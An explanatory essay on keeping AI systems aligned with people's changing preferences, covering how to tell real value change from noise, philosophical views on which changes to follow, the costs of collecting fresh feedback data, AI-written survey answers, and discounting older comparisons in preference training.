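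Suppose a navigation company asks 100 drivers to choose between pairs of routes, in one session in March and another in September. Ten of the pairs appear twice in each session, with other questions between the repeats. In both months, drivers contradict themselves within the session on 18% of these pairs. Their first answers in September differ from their first answers in March on 26%.

If the company had asked only once in each month, it might have concluded that a quarter of its drivers' preferences had changed. But 18% of the answers would have differed anyway. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of going against what the driver really prefers. Two answers then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If the preference itself has reversed, they disagree the other 82% of the time. Writing c for the share of preferences that reversed,

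0.26 = 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c

which gives c = 0.125. One preference in eight has reversed, half of what the raw figure suggested.

A third session the following March would show whether the change lasted, as a third interview did in the General Social Survey. If the change lasted, about 18% of the new answers will differ from September's and 26% from the first March's. If September was unusual, perhaps because of roadworks, the two figures will be reversed.

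The company should also ask drivers for their reasons when they gave one answer twice in March and the opposite answer twice in September. With 100 drivers and ten pairs, there are 1,000 sets of four answers. About 96 of them will show this pattern, and about 82 of those will be real reversals. A driver who says the coast road is always jammed has changed her beliefs. If she now drives her mother, who gets carsick on bends, her situation has changed. If she no longer wants to drive fast through villages where children walk to school, her values have changed, and her answers to other questions about speed are probably out of date too.

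Several things can spoil the test. Drivers who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which lowers the rate within sessions and makes noise look like change. Close calls raise the rates within and between sessions alike, so comparing the two still works, but the estimates of one in eight and 82 out of 96 depend on every choice being equally hard. People are also imperfect judges of their own reasons. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that the participants with the most stable answers relied on few features but reported that more mattered. They still conclude that choices alone can't explain why preferences changed and that developers will need to collect people's reasoning as well.

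### Which real changes to follow

The test doesn't show whether a change deserves to be followed. A frightened person can give the same answer, and the same false reason for it, in every session. Someone who has believed propaganda for years will answer just as consistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several causes of preference change, including learning, reflection, drift, deliberate effort and adaptation to what is available. For example, a woman whose employer has refused to promote her for ten years may stop wanting a promotion. A job-search assistant that learns from her clicks will then stop showing her senior jobs.

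It would be a mistake to reject every change that somebody else brought about. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach children fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Most people approve of both.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to decide which changes to follow, and two invented cases help to compare them. North House and South House are blocks of flats with 100 adult residents each. In each block, the residents' association uses an AI system to shortlist new tenants, and the system learns from residents' choices between applicants. Over ten years, the number of residents who would turn away members of a religious minority falls from 60 to 30 in North House and rises from 30 to 60 in South House.

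The simplest proposal is to follow people's present values. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base his own decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. This seems right for emails, since the woman would be annoyed to get brisk drafts just because she used to prefer them. In the two housing blocks, the system would follow the current majority, so it would stop excluding the minority in North House and start excluding it in South House. The defence that nobody appointed the developer to correct the residents' opinions is a good one when they are choosing the colour of the stairwell, but it is less convincing when they are deciding where other people may live.

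Present values can also be hard to identify. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who at 1pm wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he has logged on he wants thirty, and afterwards he wishes it had been five. While he is logged on, the newest data would favour thirty minutes. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) considers Bill, a lifelong atheist who is overcome by terror on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew argues that Bill still holds his old values and that fear has cut the usual connection between them and his actions. Brenda, by contrast, has really changed. She finds God in front of Michelangelo's Pietà and asks for a priest after a car accident on the way home. An assistant that knew only that Bill and Brenda had each asked for a priest couldn't tell whose values had changed.

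Pettigrew's own answer is that a person should decide on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values that each self gives it:

U(outcome) = w₁ × U₁(outcome) + w₂ × U₂(outcome) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(outcome)

A self can earn more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, shares memories and beliefs with her, or has similar values. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics, and now she has to choose between a friend's band and a university place. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the selves whose work earned her that place.

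The weights determine how much difference this makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her past selves value the band at 1 and physics at 0.2, while her present and future selves value the band at 0.1 and physics at 0.9. Physics wins if her past selves have less than half of the total weight. Under the theory, Blandine chooses the exact weights, which is reasonable when she is making her own decision. It's much less clear that an assistant may set them for her. If it gave her old and new preferences equal weight over her objections, it would be overruling her on the basis of preferences she used to have.

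In the example of the flats, averaging the old and new figures slows change in either direction. With equal weights, both blocks come out at 45 objectors, so neither system excludes the minority. But this depends on where the blocks started. If the number of objectors had fallen from 70 to 40 in North House and risen from 40 to 70 in South House, both averages would be 55 and both systems would exclude the minority. Also, many of the residents of ten years ago have moved out, so they aren't earlier selves of the present ones.

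Another proposal is to follow what people would endorse if they were better informed and had thought about it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats this as a partial solution that works when people are learning. The traveller who has never heard of the shortcut would want to take it if she knew about it. If opinion in South House turned because of a false rumour about crime, better-informed residents would drop their objections, so the system should ignore those objections. But some residents may have the facts right and still not want the minority next door.

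Whether someone endorses a change can also depend on when they are asked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man who doesn't want children into adopting. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. His endorsement is sincere, but the manipulation that produced it was plainly wrong. Asking beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because many people who become parents without being manipulated wouldn't have endorsed, in advance, the values that parenthood gave them. In both blocks of flats, the majority would probably endorse its present view and reject the one it held ten years ago.

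One way to decide which changes to follow is to look at how they happened. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on the subject, argues that values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor hold back legitimate ones. Ammann proposes to judge a change by how far the person steered it and could have stopped it. Suppose one man gives up meat after a year of reading about farming and trying recipes, and another does so because a sect cut him off from his friends until he agreed. Only the first man steered the change, but a meal planner may eventually hold the same data on both.

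Many changes fall in between. Someone might give up meat after a recommender system has shown him farm videos every evening for a month. He never looked for them but could have stopped watching, and the company behind the system wanted his attention and didn't care about his diet. Developers rarely have enough information to judge such a case. The criterion also doesn't depend on which values people end up with. A change passes if residents of South House turned against the minority after long and open debate, but fails if a letting company secretly manipulated the residents of North House into tolerance, even if the result is welcome.

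*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that an AI system instead follow the norms of its social role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, leaves people room to change, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. Companies already do something like this when they pay people to compare answers. They usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and seldom which one the rater would personally like to receive. New comparisons of this kind would show whether people's ideas of good help have changed.

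A fair letting agent doesn't sort applicants by religion. On this view, the system should have ignored the North House majority ten years ago and should ignore the South House majority today. This is the only proposal that protects the applicants in both blocks whatever the residents think and however they came to think it.

This protection depends on how good the norms are, and norms change too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes unwritten norms, which usually change slowly but can shift quickly once a change gathers momentum, from written ones, which legislators can change deliberately. Where the law allows or requires landlords to choose tenants by religion, the norms of a letting agent's role may not protect applicants. To protect them, somebody has to judge that excluding people for their religion is wrong. The other proposals also need that judgement to protect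 applicants reliably, because none of them favours tolerance as such.

### Who may decide

When a change mainly affects the person herself, she should decide whether the assistant follows it, and the assistant can ask her. It might tell the woman that she has been choosing warmer drafts and offer to make them the default. She may agree, or she may say that the fortnight was unusual. Asking is less reliable where hardship has shaped what someone wants, because the woman who gave up on promotion will say that she isn't interested. A job-search assistant could still show her a senior post occasionally, which would take her a few seconds to look at and give her a chance to become interested again.

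Developers need to consult more widely about changes that affect other people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows. It warns against relying on vote counts alone. If most of the people who label training data don't notice a kind of discrimination, a model that weights their answers equally will reproduce it. Developers could instead consult the people most exposed to the harm, or give the strongest objection decisive weight. In South House, 60 residents out of 100 look like a majority, but the applicants they would turn away have no vote, and a new sample of residents would leave those applicants out too.

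Giving people a veto is risky because it protects whatever rule is already in place. If any group could block an update, the 30 remaining objectors in North House could have kept the old shortlist forever. Somebody also has to decide who counts as having a stake. Legislatures and courts have an advantage here, because public rules determine who may change the law and how, and people who lose can campaign to change it back. But they are slow, and in some countries the government is the source of the propaganda.

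The decision often falls to the developer, who chooses whom to ask, when to ask and whether to retrain. Leaving the model alone doesn't avoid the decision, because a shortlisting model trained ten years ago still applies the views of the people who were residents then. The most defensible course is to follow confirmed changes in personal taste quickly, but to hold back changes in how a system treats third parties until someone with the authority to change the rules has done so. In South House, the developer would keep the new answers out of training and tell the association why. Residents who disagree could take their case to the people who make housing law, who could also hear from the applicants.

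## Collecting new data and estimating the cost

A developer who suspects that people's values have changed can look for evidence in six main places. The prices below are rough estimates based on rates advertised in late 2026.

| Source | What it reveals | Who is missing | How fast it arrives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demonstrations | How someone does a whole task, including details nobody thought to ask about | Most users, since the developer hires specialists | Weeks | About $200 each for skilled writing |
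| Paid comparisons | Trade-offs between options the developer picked | People who don't do paid online studies | Days | About 18 cents each |
| Ratings and corrections | Whether an answer served the person who asked | Users who say nothing, and everyone who isn't a user | Minutes | Very little |
| Behaviour logs | What people do when nobody is questioning them | Non-users | At once | Storage and safeguards |
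| Repeated surveys | How many people hold a view, and whether the number is moving | People who drop out | Days for a round, months for a trend | About $7 per person per round |
| Interviews and deliberation | People's reasons, and their views after reflection | People with little spare time | Weeks or months | About $11 per person with a chatbot, far more in a meeting hall |

### Paid demonstrations and comparisons

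Demonstrations cost so much because each one takes hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026, in Chinese) follows a writer called Katya who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The work turned out to be for Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

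The AI company pays more than the worker receives. The Information reported that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, an hour of Katya's time costs the AI company $67.50, and an answer that takes her three hours costs just over $200.

Specialists can earn far more. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with stated hourly rates. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 for maths and science, and the platforms' medians ranged from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an even higher rate for civil rights attorneys. Developers pay these rates for expertise, such as a lawyer's ability to tell whether a contract clause will hold up. But a lawyer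 knows no more than anyone else about how warm an email should be. A developer who wants to follow ordinary tastes needs ordinary people, who are much cheaper to hire.

Many researchers find participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges companies a 42.857% fee on top (*What is your pricing?*). Suppose a developer pays $15 an hour and each participant completes 40 comparisons in 20 minutes. Each participant earns $5, and the developer pays $7.14 including the fee, or about 18 cents per comparison. A representative sample costs nothing extra, but it still includes only people who do online studies for money.

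That limitation affects a lot of published research. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Most comparison tasks also gave them no way to reject both answers. That is a bigger problem when values are changing, because someone who has come to want a third kind of email still has to pick one of the two old kinds, and will look content with it in the data.

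### Ratings, corrections and logs

Users produce evidence by using a system, such as when they press a thumbs-up button, ask for a rewrite, or send a draft unchanged. This evidence arrives quickly and comes from the people the system is supposed to serve. But users who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and some may rate dishonestly.

Logs avoid the first problem because they cover every user, including those who don't feel like giving an opinion. But they are harder to interpret, since someone in a hurry may send a draft she doesn't much like. Logs also contain only the choices that the system offered. If an assistant always writes briskly, its logs can't show whether anyone would choose a chatty draft, so it has to offer one now and then. The data are nearly free, but the developer needs people's consent to use them and has to keep them safe.

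Some developers use data that people produced for other purposes. Kirk and colleagues found papers that used votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow as ratings of text, without the voters' knowledge. A vote on a joke in 2019 is weak evidence of what the voter would want from an assistant today.

### Asking again after something has happened

A rating given right after an answer comes too early to show how well the answer worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect a second rating later. When someone talks to a chatbot, a language model checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for trust, relevance, accuracy and other qualities.

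The extension then watches the user's Gmail account. When she opens an email on the same topic, it counts the different words that the email and the conversation have in common and divides by the number of different words in the two together. If the result is above 0.5, BITE shows her the old conversation and asks whether she would rate it differently now. Someone who had asked about cheap places to visit might see this question when her booking confirmation arrives. (The threshold is high. Few booking confirmations share half their vocabulary with a chat about beaches, so the extension probably missed many related events.)

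Eight people used BITE for two weeks. All were between 18 and 34, and five were students. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The revisions were as follows:

| Quality rated | Raised | Lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
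| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if ratings had no real tendency to rise or fall. Only the fall in trust is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Interviews suggested why people changed their ratings. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his scores for an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. In cases like these, people had learned something about the answer, but what they wanted from an answer hadn't changed. A delayed rating is therefore better evidence of whether the chatbot gave people what they wanted, but it doesn't show that they now want something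 else.

Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is. If six of the eight had come to trust the answers less, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The 71 pairs of ratings add less information than 71 independent pairs would, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar. All 29 changes in clarity were downward. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go up or down, all 29 would go the same way only about once in 270 million tries, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The usual approximation for this test gives that p-value when only four people change and all four move in the same direction. The study also tested five qualities. If they were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would look significant.

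The study had no comparison group either. Every second rating followed a related email, so the fall in trust might come from being asked twice. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her more critical of the chatbot's praise. A larger trial could ask half its users again after a related event and the other half at a random time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100, or roughly $5 to $11 per pair of ratings. At the same rates, paying 400 people, enough to estimate a percentage to within about five points, would cost at most $40,000.

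### Interviews and public deliberation

Ratings seldom include reasons, and a developer needs reasons to tell a change of values from a change of circumstances. Interviews can collect reasons, but they used to be too slow. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot produced a card from each conversation describing what the participant thought mattered in that situation. One card was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph.

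89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if other people did not vote their value the wisest. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had marked them as experts. The cards also give more guidance than statements such as "The AI should be fun," which people had agreed on in an earlier online deliberation.

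A language model wrote the cards, and people may approve a flattering version of what they said. Satisfaction with the process doesn't show that the cards predict anyone's choices, and three requests are very few. But the method is cheap. At $15 an hour plus Prolific's fee, an interview costs about $11 if it takes half an hour, or about $5,400 for 500 people.

In-person deliberation costs far more because it means paying for rooms, travel, facilitators and several days of everyone's time. Convening 100 citizens to discuss the tone of emails would clearly not be worth the expense. A slow discussion that includes the applicants is easier to justify for the letting system in South House, where a change in residents' views would shut other people out of a home.

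### Fresh samples and fixed panels

To measure change over time, a developer can question new people in every round or go back to the same ones. Going back gives a more precise estimate of change, because each person's lasting peculiarities cancel out. If a share p of people prefer the chatty draft, n people answer in each round, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers in the two rounds, then

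standard error of the change = √(2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / n)

If each round surveys a fresh sample of people, the correlation between their answers in the two rounds (ρ) is zero. With 500 people in each round and opinion evenly split, the margin of error for the change between rounds is then about 6.2 percentage points. If the same 500 people return and ρ is 0.7, it falls to 3.4 points. At that correlation, a panel of 150 would measure the change as precisely as two fresh samples of 500.

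However, a panel describes only the people who joined it. In the block of 100 flats discussed earlier, half the households moved out over five years, and support for quiet hours fell from 70% to 45%. Nobody who stayed had changed their mind, so a panel of the original households would still have reported 70%. A common compromise is to replace perhaps a fifth of the panel in each round. Researchers can then use the continuing members to detect changes in individuals and the newcomers to detect changes in the population.

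Both designs need a core of questions that never change. If the developer rewords a question or swaps in better-written drafts, a different answer may reflect the new wording rather than a change in people's values. Drafts from a 2023 model should stay in the core even after they look clumsy, because they are the only drafts for which the developer has answers from 2023. If 10 of 40 comparisons are core questions, 30 remain for new situations, such as how long a detour an electric-car driver would accept to reach a charger.

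#### Who drops out

Some people drop out of panels sooner than others. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, list characteristics that earlier studies linked to dropping out, including being male, having less education, not owning a home and having few social contacts. They also note that researchers lose track of people who move, and that people often move because they have changed jobs, retired, started a family or separated.

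Events that make people drop out of a panel, such as moving house, are also likely to change what they want, so a panel tends to lose the members who are most useful for updating the model. Suppose 100 of 500 members go through such an event in a year, and 50 of them reverse a preference, which is 10% of the panel. If half of those 100 drop out, along with a tenth of everyone else, 410 people remain and only 25 of them have changed, so the developer measures about 6% instead of 10%. Inviting more people of the same age and sex won't correct this, because the missing people differ in what has happened to them. It helps more to ask members whether they plan to move and whom to contact if they do.

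Estimates of how many people leave a longitudinal study vary widely, and Prolific's *Longitudinal study FAQs* gives a range from none to half. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, 254 of 331 people (77%) came back after a year, and nearly all of the others had stopped using the website. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment in which 1,798 people were due to complete five sessions. 80% finished when the sessions were a week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart. Raising pay from £6 to £9 an hour made no significant difference.

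The researchers suggest shorter intervals, but their results don't support this for tracking values, because the weekly group had to stay for only four weeks and the other group for sixteen. If the weekly group had kept shrinking at the same rate for sixteen weeks, 41% would have been left, a smaller share than in the other group. With weekly sessions, a developer who needs a year of data would pay for many more sessions without keeping more participants.

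#### Fixed dates and warning signs

Collecting data on fixed dates provides a baseline and can pick up changes that nobody complains about. But if a preference reverses the day after a quarterly round, the change goes unmeasured for three months. The alternative is to collect data when there are signs that preferences may have changed, such as more rewritten drafts, more cancelled subscriptions, or a driver's first stop at a charging station.

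Each warning sign needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose users normally rewrite 10% of an assistant's drafts, and the developer checks 400 drafts a week. The expected number of rewrites is 40, with a standard deviation of 6, so an alarm set at 58 rewrites would go off by chance in about one week in 740. That rate is acceptable for a single sign. With 20 independent signs, the developer should expect one or two false alarms a year, which is still affordable if each alarm leads the developer to collect only a small sample.

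Collecting data after an alarm also tends to capture unusual weeks. If users start rewriting drafts during a postal strike, new comparisons will record how people write when their parcels are late. A developer should therefore collect comparisons again a few months later before treating the change as lasting. Quarterly rounds of data collection, plus small extra rounds after an alarm, seem a sensible default for a product with many users. For a single user, it is usually enough to collect data only after an alarm.

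### Answers written by AI

Some of the new data may come from chatbots, because a paid worker can paste a question into one and submit the reply. The chatbot may have learned its preferences from older data, so its answers can hide a change in what people prefer. Suppose the share of people who prefer brisk emails has fallen from 73% to 27%, but the workers' chatbots still choose the brisk draft 73% of the time. If chatbots supply 1% of the answers, the developer will measure 27.5%, and if they supply 9%, it will measure 31%. If they supply 84%, the developer will measure 66% and would conclude that little had changed.

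Researchers have found rates close to all three. The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. The count excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average worker does.

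Studies that ask for written answers find more AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which can raise the sample size a study needs by up to 30%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), the same short survey drew suspected AI answers from 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. Counts of copying and pasting overstate the problem because people copy and paste for many reasons. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something.

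These figures concern people who get help from a chatbot. An AI agent can also fill in an entire survey by itself, and so far that seems rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objects that outsiders cannot test the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, answer that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a believable account for months. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

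Their argument is reasonable for now, but agents are improving. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught careless use of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent.

Participants can use AI to answer comparison questions even though these require no writing. Among the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% included an AI-supplied attitude, preference or other personal judgement, and 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers checks only free text. Researchers had paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions on which they had made a decision, including all 60 where the instructions banned AI.

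The cheapest protection against AI-written answers is to choose the platform carefully. Asking people not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected four of the 50 they didn't ask, but a difference of four people could easily be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, because 29% of people then gave useless replies such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

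Tracking individuals looks more promising, since a few people cause most of the problem. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate that Sehgal and colleagues measured would fall from 1.0% to 0.4%. Tracking is easier in a panel because the same people return, but a member who uses the same chatbot to answer every round may appear to have very steady values. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, so a member who never does is worth checking.

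### A yearly budget

AI companies spend heavily on human data. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) cites an estimate by Garrett Lord, whose company sells such data, that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a lower figure for OpenAI, which expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, falling to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. 茄子 reports that Mercor, which supplies human data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models.

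Much of this money pays for skilled work in fields such as law, medicine and programming, so it is a poor guide to the cost of keeping a value model current. For a better estimate, suppose a company runs an email assistant with a single reward model for all its users. It wants 500 usable sets of 40 comparisons every quarter, or 80,000 comparisons a year. It expects to discard one set in ten because of carelessness or suspected AI use, but must still pay for the discarded sets.

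The company also expects to lose 15% of its panel between rounds. If it replaces the 75 people who leave each time, it pays for the same number of sessions as before, but only about 307 of the original 500 will still be there in the fourth round. If it wants 500 people who have answered all four times, it must start with 814, which adds about $4,700 over the year. The budget assumes replacement because it is cheaper and brings in newcomers.

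| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Panel comparisons | 4 rounds × 500 people ÷ 0.9 × $7.14 | $15,900 |
| Extra rounds after alarms | 2 rounds × 200 people ÷ 0.9 × $7.14 | $3,200 |
| New demonstrations | 100 × 3 hours × $67.50 | $20,300 |
| Training | 4 runs × 64 processors × 24 hours × $3 | $18,400 |
| Evaluation by fresh people | 4 rounds × 200 people ÷ 0.9 × $7.14 | $6,300 |
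| Staff | Half of one post at $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | $164,100 |

The figures for training and staff are assumptions, and training a frontier model would cost far more, but the proportions are still useful. The panel accounts for less than a tenth of the total, so surveying fewer people would save little. Collecting 100 demonstrations costs more than collecting 80,000 comparisons does. The largest expense is paying the person who writes the questions, investigates alarms and decides what the answers mean.

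Monthly rounds would raise the total to about $245,000, even if staff hours stayed the same. This would be a waste for opinions that shift by half a percentage point a year, and the money would be better spent on people Prolific doesn't reach, such as older users recruited by post. A company with a separate reward model for each user would have a different budget, because it could refit a few weights per person instead of paying for full training runs.

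### How often developers retrain

In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic already described updating its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh comparisons. As the assistant improved, it began to give answers unlike any that people had compared before, and the reward model was unreliable on them. Fresh comparisons of the new answers corrected this. The weekly updates were not a response to changes in people's values.

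Logs allow much shorter cycles. In 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was using data on which suggestions people accepted to retrain its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. It did this several times a day, and each cycle took about two hours. This works because the model makes an enormous number of suggestions and programmers accept or reject each one within seconds. It would not work for career advice, because people may not know for years whether the advice was good.

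The companies behind the big chatbots release new versions every few months, but they rarely say how much recent feedback went into each one or how old the rest of the data is, so readers can't tell much from a release date about how current a model's values are. If the email company takes two weeks to collect each round of data and another four to train and check the model, the newest data will be up to six weeks old when the model goes into service and up to 19 weeks old when the next version replaces it. The great majority of the comparisons in the company's archive will be older.

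## Training on old and new data together

After two years of quarterly rounds, the email company has about 160,000 comparisons. If its users' tastes changed last month, almost all of those comparisons reflect what people used to want. Training on only the new ones would work badly, because a few weeks of comparisons won't cover every kind of email that people write, and a reward model fitted to so little data makes large random errors. But if the company gives every comparison equal weight, the reward model will mostly reflect the old tastes.

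### Four ways to treat the old data

The simplest method is to pool all the data and give each comparison the same weight. A window keeps only recent data, such as the last 12 months. Discounting keeps all the data but multiplies a comparison's weight by a discount factor for every month of its age. With a factor of 0.9, a comparison counts for 0.9 after one month, 0.81 after two and 0.28 after a year. The company can also look for a break, a date when people's choices changed, and restart training with only the data collected since.

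Suppose the company collects the same number of comparisons every month, and after 24 months its users' preference between brisk and chatty drafts reverses. If it pools the data, the new comparisons don't outnumber the old ones until month 25 after the reversal. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, they outweigh the old ones in month 7. By then the new comparisons carry as much weight as 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.2 months of fresh data, and the 24 old months carry as much as 4.4. The table gives the new comparisons' share of the total weight.

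| Treatment | After 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months | Effective data if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 4% | 20% | 23% | 33% | 50% | 24 months |
| 12-month window | 8% | 50% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 11% | 49% | 54% | 73% | 93% | 16 months |
| Restart at the break | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24 months, or 1 after a false alarm |

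The last column shows the loss from each treatment if the preference never changed. Unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With a factor of 0.9 per month, 24 months of data count as 9.2² / 5.2, or about 16 months. Random errors in the fitted rewards are then about 22% larger than with pooling. A longer archive hardly helps, because the effective amount at 0.9 never exceeds 19 months.

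Nobody would notice the loss for ordinary work emails, which get thousands of comparisons a month, but it matters more for rare requests. If the company gets only five comparisons a month about letters of condolence, it has 120 after two years, and discounting makes them as informative as 81 undiscounted ones. The typical error in estimating a reward difference of 1 rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

A lower discount factor tracks changes faster but wastes more data. At 0.8, the new data outweigh the old in month 4, but if opinion hasn't changed, 24 months of data are only as informative as 9 equally weighted months. At 0.95, the new data outweigh the old in month 11, and the 24 months are as informative as 21. Discounting helps very little when opinion moves by only half a percentage point a year, as it might through generational replacement. An estimate that pools 24 months of data equally would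 be about 0.5 points behind current opinion, compared with about 0.3 points for one discounted at 0.9.

With either the 12-month window or the discount factor of 0.9, the new data outweigh the old in month 7, but the two methods make different errors. After a year, the window has dropped the old preference completely, while the discounted data still give it 27% of the weight. A reward model trained on the discounted data would then score the two drafts 0.44 apart in favour of the chatty one, when the true difference is 1. This error matters less than it seems because optimising the policy exaggerates differences. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.44 is enough to make the assistant favour the chatty draft by about 80 to one.

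Restarting works best if the company finds the right date. Twenty choices were enough to detect one woman's complete reversal, but smaller changes take more data to find, and a gradual change has no single date. Restarting after a false alarm also discards useful data, and one month of data gives random errors about five times as large as 24 months do. It makes sense to discount older data by default and restart only after a large change that the company has already distinguished from noise.

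### Discounting in direct preference optimisation

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built discounting into direct preference optimisation, the method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They first posted their version in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It needs a date for every comparison. For each one, let

m = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) for the preferred answer − the same quantity for the rejected answer

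Training then minimises

loss = sum over all comparisons of −γ^age × log σ(m)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the discount factor, and a comparison's age is the number of time steps since someone made it, with the newest at zero. The term −log σ(m) is large when the policy ranks the two answers the wrong way round and close to zero when it ranks them correctly with confidence. Multiplying by γ^age makes a mistake about an old comparison change the policy less. With γ = 1, the formula is ordinary direct preference optimisation.

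The simplest test used artificial preferences over 100 time steps, with 20 comparisons per step. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed at their new position. Discounting predicted over 80% of the final preferences correctly with every discount factor tested between 0.5 and 0.97. A window of 33 steps, about the length of the last stable period, did equally well in the end but needed more training. Longer windows included contradictory comparisons and did worse.

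Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of comparisons that they had altered to contain a change:

- In survey questions about global issues, American answers gradually turned into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with around 55% for the ordinary method.
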